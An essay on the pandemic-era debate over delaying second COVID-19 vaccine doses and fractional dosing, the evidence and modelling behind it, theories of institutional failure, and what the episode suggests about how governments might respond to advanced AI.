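If one dose has 80 percent efficacy, giving 100 people one dose each protects 80 of them. If two doses have 95 percent efficacy, giving 50 people two doses each protects about 48. Tabarrok (2024), in *The economic way of thinking in a pandemic*, reduces the argument to 2 × 0.8 > 0.95. Writing e₁ for the efficacy of one dose and e₂ for the efficacy of two, single doses protect more people in the short run whenever

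e₁ > e₂ / 2.

With 95 percent for two doses, the threshold is 47.5 percent.

This assumes everyone is equally vulnerable, but most countries vaccinated the oldest first, so a postponed second dose went to someone slightly lower on the priority list. If that person's risk of dying is r times the first person's, giving each of them one dose is better when e₁(1 + r) > e₂. If one dose is 80 percent effective and two doses are 95 percent effective, this holds when the second person's risk is more than about 19 percent of the first person's.

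Keeling, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *The impacts of SARS-CoV-2 vaccine dose separation and targeting*, give a less favorable example. England could give two doses to its 500,000 people over 90, protecting them by 80 percent, or one dose to the million people over 87, protecting them by 50 percent. For single doses to prevent as many deaths, the younger half of the larger group would need at least 60 percent of the older half's risk of dying. This is a close call because that risk climbs steeply at those ages.

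The calculation also assumes that protection lasts until the second dose. If protection started at 80 percent and lost 4 percent of its value each week, it would reach the threshold in about 13 weeks.

### How well did one dose work?

Pfizer's trial report gave an efficacy of only 52 percent between the first dose and the second, barely above the threshold. But that figure includes the days right after the injection, before the immune system had responded. In a letter to the New England Journal of Medicine, Skowronski and De Serres (2021) recalculated the efficacy from documents Pfizer had given the FDA.

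| Period counted | Cases, vaccine | Cases, placebo | Efficacy (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dose to second dose | 39 | 82 | 52.4% (29.5–68.4) |
| Day 7 to second dose | 18 | 57 | 68.5% (46.5–81.5) |
| Day 14 to second dose | 2 | 27 | 92.6% (69.0–98.3) |
| From 7 days after second dose | 9 | 172 | 94.8% (89.8–97.6) |

Subtracting the second row from the first gives 21 cases in the vaccine group and 25 in the placebo group during the first week, so the vaccine had almost no effect yet. Postponing the second dose adds weeks at the end of the gap, when the first dose is already working, so the day-14 figure is the better guide for those weeks. Public Health Ontario's *Review of “Safety and efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA COVID-19 vaccine”* (2020) lists the trial's efficacy as 90.5 percent in the week after the second injection, when most of the protection probably still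 came from the first.

But the 92.6 percent rests on 29 cases and roughly one week of observation, so no one could infer from it how well a single dose would protect an 85-year-old in week ten. A January 2021 opinion piece in The BMJ called it imprudent to rely on one dose on such evidence, when placebo-controlled trials had proved that two gave about 95 percent protection.

### From a blog post to national policy

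Tabarrok raised the idea tentatively on 8 December 2020, the day the FDA released its review of Pfizer's data. Later that month, in Marginal Revolution's *Double the Inoculated Population with One Dose*, he called it "deadly cautious" to hold second doses in reserve. He also quoted an article by the epidemiologist Michael Mina and the writer Zeynep Tufekci, who wanted trials to start immediately. Volunteers at low risk, such as health workers with good protective equipment, would receive either a second dose or a placebo, to show how long protection from one dose lasted. Tabarrok added that governments should pay Pfizer and Moderna enough to make them comfortable selling perhaps half as many doses.

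Mowshowitz made the case for delaying second doses in his 17 December review, "The First Dose". He read Moderna's data as showing 87 percent efficacy after one dose and 97 percent after two, so a second dose would add little, while giving that dose to an unvaccinated person would raise their protection from nothing to 87 percent. Readers in the comment thread *Am I the only one who doesn’t understand the Moderna Efficacy Table* concluded that he had misread a column and that the figures were closer to 80 and 95 percent. One of them thought his main point probably still stood, and it did, because 80 is far more than half of 95. But the corrected figures suggest that a person who waits for the second dose gives up more protection than he had estimated.

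British officials considered delaying second doses before the bloggers did. In his witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, quotes minutes from the Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI), which advises the government on vaccines. On 30 November the committee looked at models in which a longer gap doubled the number of people with one dose and prevented more deaths, provided that the first dose worked well. It kept a 28-day schedule for the time being. The committee's chair, Wei Shen Lim, explains in his *Third Witness Statement* (2025) that the JCVI could not recommend a schedule outside the terms of the vaccine's temporary authorization.

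Then the more contagious Alpha variant spread through England. On 21 December, officials from the health department and the prime minister's office asked Jonathan Van-Tam, the deputy chief medical officer, about prioritizing first doses, and he replied that he was already working on it. He stressed that he wanted to delay the second dose, not cancel it. The JCVI agreed the next day to allow gaps of up to 12 weeks between doses.

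The evidence for delaying second doses was better for AstraZeneca's vaccine than for Pfizer's. AstraZeneca's trials had included gaps of different lengths, and the longer ones produced stronger immune responses. Pfizer's trials had not included different gaps, but the JCVI extended the policy to Pfizer's vaccine because it saw no strong reason to expect a substantially different result. On the evening of 29 December, Whitty and Van-Tam called Pfizer. Whitty recalls that the company understood the public-health case but could not endorse the change.

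Britain announced the policy on 30 December. In a letter to doctors, the UK's four chief medical officers acknowledged that postponing appointments would distress patients. They argued that for every 1,000 people who got a second dose in January, for little extra protection, 1,000 others would miss a first dose that could take them from no protection to at least 70 percent.

The FDA refused to follow. In a statement on 4 January 2021, Hahn and Marks called longer gaps between doses, single doses, half doses and mixing vaccines premature without trial data. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention soon allowed a wait of up to six weeks, but as an exception. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota, publicly postponed his own second dose, hoping to save somebody else. Tabarrok wrote on Marginal Revolution that by early March the United States had given 25 million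 second doses, each of which could have been somebody's first.

Canada had less vaccine and went much further in delaying second doses. Quebec was already delaying them when British Columbia adopted a four-month gap between doses at the start of March. Days later, Canada's National Advisory Committee on Immunization strongly recommended the same gap for the whole country.

### The case for keeping to the trial schedule

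Anthony Fauci and the cardiologist Eric Topol argued that a longer gap did not follow the science, because no trial had tested it. Lizzie (2021), in *What is the landscape of uncertainty outside the clinical trial's methods?*, a guest post on a statistics blog, describes Fauci's position as doing exactly what the trial did, and wonders how uncertainty grows as a policy moves away from a trial's methods. Her question frames the problem better, because the dispute was about how much people could still infer from the trial if the second dose came at week six or week twelve.

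Tabarrok answered that there was nothing medically special about the three-week gap. The companies had chosen a short gap to finish their trials sooner, and waiting eight weeks would have delayed authorization by at least four weeks. Most vaccines leave more time between doses because the cells behind long-term immune memory take months to mature, so there was reason to think a longer gap would make the final protection stronger. This was a sound argument about the second dose, but it was less help in judging how well people would be protected while they waited. Both sides had only a few weeks of trial data on that question.

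Some virologists, including Florian Krammer, feared that millions of half-protected people would give the virus a chance to evolve resistance. Fortune (2021) reported the same worry in January, along with a fear that untested schedules would undermine confidence in vaccines. A British advisory group on respiratory viruses judged the risk of resistance impossible to quantify but "likely to be small". It thought resistant variants would most likely come from growing immunity after natural infection, and it weighed the danger against more than 1,000 deaths a day. Critics of the objection pointed out on Marginal Revolution that few people had warned about mutations when they were hoping for a vaccine with 60 percent efficacy. The FDA authorized Johnson & Johnson's single-dose vaccine despite the worry about resistance.

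Delaying second doses also risked people never coming back for them. The JCVI discussed missed second doses in November but did not settle how to prevent them. Canada's committee replied that a late dose does not mean restarting the course, and that the country had already secured a second dose for every adult. This addressed the supply problem but did not ensure that people would keep an appointment four months away.

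The trust argument, which resembled the FDA's argument for its two-month rule, was that changing the schedule weeks after authorization could suggest that officials were improvising. Supporters of the change mostly replied by asking for numbers. The Marginal Revolution post's writer demanded "Show your work people!" after finding no calculation that showed the expected harm outweighed the benefit.

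Tabarrok's 2024 retrospective attributes the American refusal to delay second doses to status quo bias, a preference for whatever is already being done. He notes that many British experts opposed the longer gap until their government adopted it and then changed their minds, while American experts, whose government had not changed its policy, did not change theirs. In August 2021, some American experts who had opposed postponing second doses argued for postponing third ones. He admits this is not proof. British opinion shifted in December 2020, just as the Alpha variant was spreading, and Van-Tam called the variant a "material change" that justified looking again.

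Tabarrok also presents the dispute as largely one between economists, who think about society, and physicians, who think about the individual patient. The British minutes don't fit this account well, because they record that a committee of medical experts had compared the deaths under each schedule a week before his first post.

### What the models predicted

Models from 2021 supported delay under some conditions. Moghadas, Vilches and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of COVID-19 vaccination strategies with a delayed second dose*, simulated the virus spreading among individual Americans and varied how quickly protection from the first dose faded. Delay could improve the results, but with Pfizer's vaccine it did not clearly prevent more infections unless that protection held steady. In another American simulation, described in The BMJ's *Delay strategy, at least for people under 65, could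 reduce deaths* (2021), there were up to 20 percent fewer deaths if people under 65 waited for their second dose.

*Importance of vaccine action and availability and epidemic severity* compared gaps of 21 and 42 days between doses in three models of the Czech epidemic. The longer gap saved more lives when the epidemic was severe, doses were scarce and the vaccine worked mainly by preventing serious illness rather than infection. The shorter gap saved more under the opposite conditions. In January 2021, England clearly had a severe epidemic and scarce doses, two of the three conditions that favoured waiting.

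Modelling by Canada's committee also showed a benefit from its plan even with a six-month gap between doses and protection fading by 4 percent a week.

### What happened after the longer gap

Single doses did somewhat worse in ordinary use than the Canadian letter had suggested, but still far better than the case for delaying second doses required. Canada's committee reviewed studies from four countries, which generally found that one Pfizer or Moderna dose was 70 to 80 percent effective for up to two months. Public Health England studied everyone in England aged 70 and over, more than 7.5 million people, and found that one dose of either Pfizer's or AstraZeneca's vaccine was about 80 percent effective against hospital admission. Protection lasted throughout the follow-up of more than six weeks.

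The wait also strengthened the response to the second dose. *Shooting at a Moving Target*, a review of vaccine research, cites a study in which people over 80 had 3.5 times the antibody response when their second Pfizer dose was delayed. Another comparison, which Keeling and colleagues used, found that levels of neutralizing antibodies (those that stop the virus from entering cells) were higher after a 12-week gap than after a four-week gap, by a factor of 1.44 for Pfizer and 2.35 for AstraZeneca. The JCVI's guess about Pfizer's vaccine was right, although the gain was smaller than AstraZeneca's.

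The Delta variant weakened the case for delaying second doses. English data from the summer of 2021 put one dose at about 31 percent effective against illness from Delta, compared with 88 percent for two doses of Pfizer's vaccine, though one dose still did much better at keeping people out of hospital. Britain had already cut the gap between doses to eight weeks in May, partly because of Delta. The people who got an early first dose in January had needed it against Alpha, so Delta could hardly have made the original decision look like a mistake, a possibility raised in Australian Times.

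Two teams have separately estimated how much England benefited from delaying second doses. Imai and colleagues at Imperial College London concluded in 2023 that the delay prevented about 58,000 hospital admissions and about 10,000 deaths between the start of vaccination and mid-September 2021, according to Community Jameel, a philanthropic organization. Keeling and colleagues estimated that it prevented 32,000 to 72,000 admissions and 4,000 to 9,000 deaths over about the same period.

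Keeling's team fitted a model to England's actual cases, admissions and deaths, then reran it with second doses at three weeks and the same number of injections each day. If the gap made no difference to the vaccines' eventual efficacy, the short schedule led to about 4,600 more deaths. If the short gap also weakened protection against infection, as the antibody data suggested, it led to about 7,400. (Totals listed elsewhere in the paper imply larger differences, of 8,100 and 13,700.)

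The model assumes that people would have behaved the same way, and the government would have lifted restrictions on the same dates, even with tens of thousands more patients in hospital. Neither is likely. A worse epidemic would probably have kept England locked down for longer, so part of the benefit may have been an earlier reopening rather than fewer deaths.

Tabarrok cites the Imperial estimate as evidence that the United States lost a significant opportunity to save lives. He is probably right that delaying second doses would have saved American lives, but the size of the English benefit does not apply to the United States. England relied heavily on AstraZeneca's vaccine, which gained most from a longer gap and which Americans never received. The United States also had more vaccine, and its shortage ended after about four months. The lower English figure, which assumes that a longer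 gap does not strengthen the second dose, is the fairer starting point for an American estimate.

Britain has kept a longer gap, recommending at least eight weeks between doses even after the shortage ended. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by Heather Hallett, published its findings on vaccines in April 2026 in its *Module 4 Report*. In her accompanying statement, Hallett counted the development and distribution of vaccines among the success stories of the pandemic.

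### Smaller doses

In January 2021, Moncef Slaoui, who had led the American vaccine program Operation Warp Speed, proposed giving some adults half doses of Moderna's vaccine. Angry Bear's *Covid Vaccine Dosing Trials?* pointed out that the proposal rested on a phase 1 trial of 42 people. Some AstraZeneca trial volunteers had also mistakenly received a half dose as their first injection, and efficacy in that group was 90 percent. But they had also waited seven or eight weeks for the second injection, so nobody could tell whether the smaller dose or the longer gap was responsible.

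Więcek, Ahuja and colleagues, in *Could Vaccine Dose Stretching Reduce COVID-19 Deaths?*, a 2021 paper whose authors include Tabarrok and the economist Michael Kremer, tried to estimate efficacy without a new phase 3 trial. They started from work by Khoury and colleagues, who had compared seven vaccines. For each one, Khoury's team divided the average level of neutralizing antibodies in vaccinated people by the average level in people who had recovered from COVID-19, which made results from different laboratories comparable. Then they plotted that ratio against the vaccine's efficacy in its trial and fitted a curve. In simplified form, the chance that a person with antibody level n is protected is

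1 / (1 + (n₅₀ / n)ᵏ),

where n₅₀ is the level that protects half of people, and k sets how steeply protection rises. Więcek and colleagues took antibody levels from early trials that had tested several doses, and read the likely efficacy of the smaller ones off the curve.

The curve flattens near the top, so a vaccine that produces plenty of antibodies can lose some with little loss of efficacy. Keeling and colleagues used the same relationship to analyze dose gaps. Dividing Pfizer's antibody level by 1.44 lowered its predicted efficacy against Alpha only from 88 to 82 percent. If halving the dose lowered efficacy no more than that, 100 full doses could become 200 half doses and protect 164 people instead of 88.

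Więcek and colleagues found that half or even quarter doses of some vaccines produced antibody levels associated with high efficacy. When they put those values into an epidemic model, vaccinating two or four times as fast greatly reduced infections and deaths. But Khoury's curve compares different vaccines at full strength, so it may not hold for different amounts of the same vaccine, and protection from a smaller dose might wear off sooner. The economists knew this, and showed that fractional dosing would still save lives across a wide range of lower efficacies. They argued that the benefits of testing it would far exceed the cost.

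Later evidence also came mainly from antibodies. In Moderna's phase 2 trial of 600 adults, half doses produced antibody levels similar to those from full doses. In October 2021 the FDA authorized a half dose of Moderna's vaccine as a booster, and a third of the adult dose of Pfizer's for children aged 5 to 11. Regulators were therefore willing to accept a smaller dose based on antibody data, at least for people who had already been vaccinated or were at low risk. But the question during the shortage was how well half doses would prevent illness in unvaccinated older adults, and these decisions didn't answer it. By October 2021, rich countries had more vaccine than people willing to take it, and most of the people who could still have benefited from smaller doses lived in poor countries.

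## Institutional failure as an explanation, and its use in arguments about AI

Some critics came to believe that late authorization, unused challenge trials and rigid dosing schedules were caused by the same institutional failure. The rationalist community already had a theory of such failures in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is best known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky wanted to explain how a society can keep making a mistake that many people know about, and when an outsider can reasonably conclude that the experts are wrong.

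His main example already involved the FDA. Some babies can't digest food and must be fed through a vein. For decades American hospitals gave them a formula made with soybean oil, and many of the babies suffered liver damage. In one trial, 37 percent of the babies on soybean oil died or needed a liver transplant, compared with 9 percent of those on fish oil. In 2012 only one American hospital could provide a better formula, and selling it across state lines was illegal.

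Yudkowsky traces failures like this to three causes:

- The people who make a decision gain little by making it well, or even lose by it.
- People who know better can't prove it to the decision-makers, who hear equally confident claims from people who are wrong.
- Everyone is stuck in a bad equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing course alone. Buyers and sellers might all prefer a new website to Craigslist, but the first to switch would find nobody to trade with.

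He admits to stretching these categories until they cover almost any failure, including cognitive bias, so fitting the vaccine cases into them does not provide much evidence for the theory.

Yudkowsky uses similar reasoning to decide when outsiders should trust their own judgment. They should rarely expect to spot a mispriced stock, because professionals get rich by finding such errors first. But nobody gets rich by correcting a central bank or a drug regulator, so their errors can last. Yudkowsky sided with economists who thought Japan's central bank was keeping money far too tight. He thinks it is much easier to pick the right side in a dispute among experts than to discover something no expert believes. Still, poor incentives are a reason to think an agency could be wrong, but they don't show that a particular critic is right.

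### Blame, credibility and deadlock

In *Lessons from the Pandemic* (2021), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell observed that people blame those who cause harm by acting and overlook harm from inaction, a tendency he called "agency bias". Critics mainly explain the FDA's behavior by combining this bias with the invisible graveyard. An official who authorizes a harmful vaccine will face its victims, while the people harmed by a delay can't be identified.

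In his post *My vaccine crackpottery* of 31 December 2020, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described behavior that fits this explanation. He noted that researchers had repeatedly halted phase 3 trials for days or weeks because one volunteer developed strange symptoms, while 10,000 people a day were dying of COVID-19. The next day he added an example from Mowshowitz. The Trump administration had promised 20 million vaccinations by the end of 2020 and delivered fewer than 3 million. Most doses were in storage, and officials seemed to care mainly that nobody got one "out of turn".

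Mowshowitz suspected that officials also feared how their reasoning would look. In *The First Dose* he blamed "fear of motive ambiguity", meaning that people avoid sensible trade-offs because making them can look uncaring. An official who accepts a small risk to volunteers to save thousands of strangers may seem cold, even if the decision turns out well. Mowshowitz also blamed "maze levels", his term for how much people in large organizations attend to internal politics instead of results.

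Fear of blame can't be the whole explanation, though. Chris Whitty and Jonathan Van-Tam faced the same incentives as their American counterparts, yet they delayed the second dose of Pfizer's vaccine without the company's endorsement, knowing they would be blamed if it went badly.

Yudkowsky's point that people who know better may be unable to prove it also applies to vaccines, though the critics said less about it. In 2020 officials were hearing from Makary and Tabarrok, but also from people who promoted hydroxychloroquine. Aaronson had been in a similar position to the officials, because amateurs often write to him claiming to have solved famous problems in mathematics or physics, and he confessed to feeling like one of those amateurs himself. The first commenter on his post accused health authorities of ignoring "much safer and simpler options" than vaccines.

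The FDA had the same problem in reverse, because it had read the trial data but most of the public could not judge the data for themselves. The two-month rule gave people a reason to believe the agency, since a government that cared only about speed would not have waited. If so, the FDA's defenders and Yudkowsky agree about the nature of the problem, and part of the delay was needed to make the agency credible.

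Aaronson also thought the system was deadlocked. He wrote that no company, agency or official could have sped things up much by acting alone, because the others would have ostracized whoever tried. Doing better, he wrote, "might have taken a whole different civilization". His explanation is plausible for challenge trials, which needed money, a laboratory to make the virus, an ethics board's approval and a regulator willing to use the results. But the NIH could have ordered the virus in March instead of August without waiting for anyone else.

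The other cases fit the deadlock explanation poorly. The FDA wrote its own two-month rule and could have written a shorter one. Britain changed its dosing schedule within weeks, through one committee and a few officials. One of Aaronson's commenters pointed out that Russia had approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020, before phase 3. That approval was reckless, but it shows that a government could leave the equilibrium.

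### When inaction looks cautious

Chappell's *Pandemic Ethics and Status Quo Risk* (2021) argues that officials misunderstood caution. In ordinary times, doing nothing is fairly safe and an untested drug may be dangerous, so it can make sense to block the drug until trials are complete. In a pandemic, doing nothing kills people. Chappell borrows a comparison with someone sitting on a railway track as a train approaches, who would be imprudent to stay there just because the exit ladder was overdue for a safety check.

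Chappell gives several examples of false caution. In April 2021, US health agencies paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine "out of an abundance of caution" after about one recipient in a million developed dangerous blood clots. That September, Britain's vaccine committee declined to recommend vaccinating children under 16, although it judged the benefits marginally greater than the known harms, because it said the British public values safety more than benefits. Chappell replies that protection from COVID-19 is itself a safety benefit. The same committee had taken a bold risk nine months earlier by delaying second doses, so its caution depended on the situation. Children were in much less danger from the virus than the old people who had been waiting for their first injections.

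To expose the bias, he asks what would have happened if delaying second doses had been the plan from the start. He doubts many people would have demanded a switch to earlier ones. In his view, regulators should have to show that a treatment's expected harms outweigh its benefits before they block it during a pandemic.

This would make regulators count both kinds of death, but it doesn't determine which total would be larger. Chappell calls the failure to approve challenge trials an especially clear example of harmful conservatism, but leaves it to others to establish whether the trials would have saved time. They probably would have saved little, given how long it took to prepare the virus. In *Lessons from the Pandemic* he went further and held the FDA causally responsible for every COVID-19 death then occurring, because it had kept experimental vaccines off the market. Econlib called this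 "almost correct", with exceptions for people who would have refused the vaccine or whom it wouldn't have protected. A much larger exception is that factories could not yet make enough doses for everyone.

Adam Omelianchuk, a former chair of a research ethics board, replied to Chappell that the FDA had already tried loosening its rules. It had authorized hydroxychloroquine and blood plasma for COVID-19 without requiring randomized trials, and doctors then took longer than they should have to learn that neither provided a significant benefit. Chappell suggested offering early access through greatly expanded trials, so that researchers would keep collecting data. This would help, but some volunteers in a randomized trial still get a placebo, so not everyone who wants the vaccine would receive it.

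Chappell also has a moral answer to the argument that delay preserved public trust. He imagines Sophie, who wanted a vaccine and died because the government blocked it. He thinks it would be wrong to sacrifice her for people who had freely refused protection, even if the delay persuaded enough hesitant people to save more lives overall. He allows an exception if those who refused would infect enough others who had no choice. His argument also assumes that hesitant people's fears are unreasonable, which is easier to defend for people who refused a vaccine after a successful phase 3 trial than for people who were wary in September 2020, soon after the reversal on hydroxychloroquine.

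### Was it civilization, or only America?

Some of Mowshowitz's readers objected that countries had handled the pandemic very differently, so he could not blame American failures on "civilizational inadequacy". Others answered that he meant one particular civilization. That reading answers the objection but weakens any prediction about AI, because several countries could build dangerous systems and a failure peculiar to the FDA is little evidence of how the others would act.

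A commenter on *Lessons from the Pandemic* took the opposite view, noting that no country had begun mass manufacturing alongside challenge trials and that even well-run countries like Switzerland and Japan were no closer to ending the pandemic. The commenter suspected that the world's elites now think so much alike that every country makes the same mistakes at once.

Each side is right about different cases. Britain and the United States authorized Pfizer's vaccine at almost the same time, and neither had a challenge trial running in 2020. But Britain stretched its vaccine supply and the United States did not, even though the FDA had at least as much reason to, with more than 3,000 Americans a day dying of COVID-19 in January 2021.

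Another objection is that these institutions produced vaccines in about 11 months, when the previous record was four years. Aaronson raised this objection himself and called the achievement heroic, though he still thought it far too slow for a disease that was killing so many people. It is fair to judge an institution by what was possible, but the critic has to know what that was. Aaronson believed that a well-run civilization would have tested and approved vaccines by March or April 2020. Even a perfectly organized challenge trial could not have finished by then. He conceded that there was "an excellent chance that I'm wrong".

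The theory that bad incentives cause institutional failure also does not easily explain why governments paid for factories before anyone knew which vaccines would work. Officials with those incentives accepted the risk of wasting billions on a policy that was both unusual and sensible.

### The critics' own forecasts

Critics who were right about single doses may have forgotten their mistaken predictions. On 24 December 2020, Mowshowitz warned that the Alpha variant could bring a large new wave of infections to the United States between March and May. The wave never came, and he later added a note to the post saying so. Yudkowsky has admitted that he expected the virus to spread through nearly everyone and did not foresee lockdowns.

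When European countries suspended AstraZeneca's vaccine in March 2021, Mowshowitz called the decision stupid and argued that vaccinated people were not getting more blood clots than usual. The link between the vaccine and clots later proved real, but he had also said the vaccine would be worth taking even if it was, which was true for most people in countries with a lot of COVID-19. Danish officials, however, calculated that Denmark was better off without the vaccine because the country had few COVID-19 deaths and plenty of other vaccines. Their calculation was the kind of cost-benefit analysis Chappell wanted, but it supported the option he considered reckless.

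These examples are too few to score the critics' record properly, but they fit Yudkowsky's advice about picking sides. On dosing, the critics backed a position that some experts were already considering, and it held up well. They did worse when they predicted the course of the epidemic or made their own estimates of how fast a vaccine could arrive.

### The FDA under its former critics

If fear of blame makes FDA officials cautious, a critic who takes over the agency should become cautious too. Makary had attacked the FDA in 2020 for being slow. In May 2025, as its commissioner, he announced a stricter policy with Vinay Prasad, the agency's vaccine chief and one of the critics of Pfizer's changed trial plan. *MASSIVE NEWS! FDA Makes Its Move*, a newsletter article that approves of the policy, reports that they would require placebo-controlled trials of COVID-19 vaccines for healthy people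 aged six months to 64. In a later internal email, Prasad wrote that the vaccines had killed at least 10 American children, and he set out tougher rules for vaccines in general.

This seems to fit the blame explanation, but circumstances had changed. By 2025 almost everyone had some immunity, so waiting for another trial was much less dangerous than in December 2020. Makary could favor speed in an emergency and more evidence afterwards without contradicting himself. The politics had also changed, since the agency now answered to Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a health secretary with a long record of opposing vaccines. And an official who announces that his own agency's vaccines killed children does not seem to be trying to avoid blame.

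Prasad's email is better evidence of one-sided counting. Chappell responded in *The FDA kills far more people than vaccines do* that identifying a harm from vaccination is not enough, because regulators have to compare it with the harm from the alternative. He had made the same complaint about the FDA when it had different leaders with different politics.

### From vaccines to AI

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna asked what the pandemic implied about "slow takeoff", in which AI becomes powerful over years instead of suddenly. Many people expect this to be safer because society could learn from weaker systems, notice warning signs and agree there was a problem. Krakovna pointed out that governments had failed to apply the lessons of SARS, that many had wasted February, and that newspapers were still comparing COVID-19 to flu in March. Unless institutions improved, she wasn't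 sure a slow takeoff would be much safer than a fast one. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, has said the pandemic lowered his confidence that humanity would rise to a challenge.

One reply to Krakovna was that institutions did act within about two months, which would be quick enough if they had years to respond to AI. People can also prevent the release of a dangerous AI system, whereas they can't prevent every new disease. In Krakovna's examples, unlike the vaccine cases, governments were not frightened enough, which is closer to what AI pessimists fear.

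In a 2021 debate, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo disagreed about how governments would respond to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. Yudkowsky cited the pandemic, mainly the FDA's decision early on to stop hospitals from using their own COVID-19 tests while the government's tests were giving bad results. He expected governments to meet AGI with "a flabbergasting level of incompetence" too, and to go wrong in a way nobody could predict.

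Ngo replied that one could just as well conclude that governments will restrict new technology and accept enormous losses to avoid even a small risk of great harm. Yudkowsky called this absurdly optimistic. He said that if it were true, governments would have banned gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Ngo said he was not predicting that governments would handle AI well, only that Yudkowsky was choosing the gloomiest interpretation. He asked what could have led anyone to forecast lockdowns. This was a good question, because an expectation of unpredictable incompetence can explain almost any mistake afterwards, but it did not help Yudkowsky foresee lockdowns, the most drastic thing governments did.

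Yudkowsky used vaccines to explain why he expected AI to have little effect on the economy before it became dangerous. He said that people could already design a vaccine in a day but bureaucracy held it back, and that being better at design would not help AI get permission. Ngo agreed that regulation was a serious obstacle but doubted it was that serious. The pandemic supports Ngo's doubt, because even without regulators, the companies would have had to test their vaccines and build up production.

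*Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022) used the pandemic to question the common hope that a smaller AI disaster would frighten governments into acting. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that COVID-19 had been such a warning about engineered diseases and that governments had still not responded adequately. One commenter on the post thought Soares had naively assumed that governments are rational and then given up on them when they weren't. Another defended the narrower claim that, although the pandemic does not prove that governments never do anything right, reformers had a rare chance to show that they could make a government perform far better than usual and had not managed it.

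AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, draws a more hopeful lesson from the same history. Its *Vaccine challenge trials* lists these trials among technologies that people had incentives to pursue but did not. If societies can hold back something that useful, perhaps they can hold back dangerous AI. However, existing rules and habits were enough to stop challenge trials, and few companies could have made large profits from them.

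A bias toward the status quo could explain why the same governments might be too strict with vaccines and too lax with AI. A company can't sell a vaccine without FDA approval, so when officials do nothing, people go without it. In most places, a company can train a powerful AI model without permission, so development continues unless officials act. In both cases, officials are less likely to be blamed if they do nothing. If governments required a license to train AI models, the same incentives could push officials toward refusing too often. People would disagree about how bad that would be, depending on whether they fear that AI will cause extinction or expect it to cure diseases.

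Others use the pandemic to argue against giving governments such power at all. Brownstone Institute's *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* warns that emergency powers over AI would outlast the emergency and become political. That argument draws on government overreach during the pandemic, not on slow vaccine approval. The vaccine cases suggest a different danger, that regulators acting within their powers will count only the harms they might cause by approving something.
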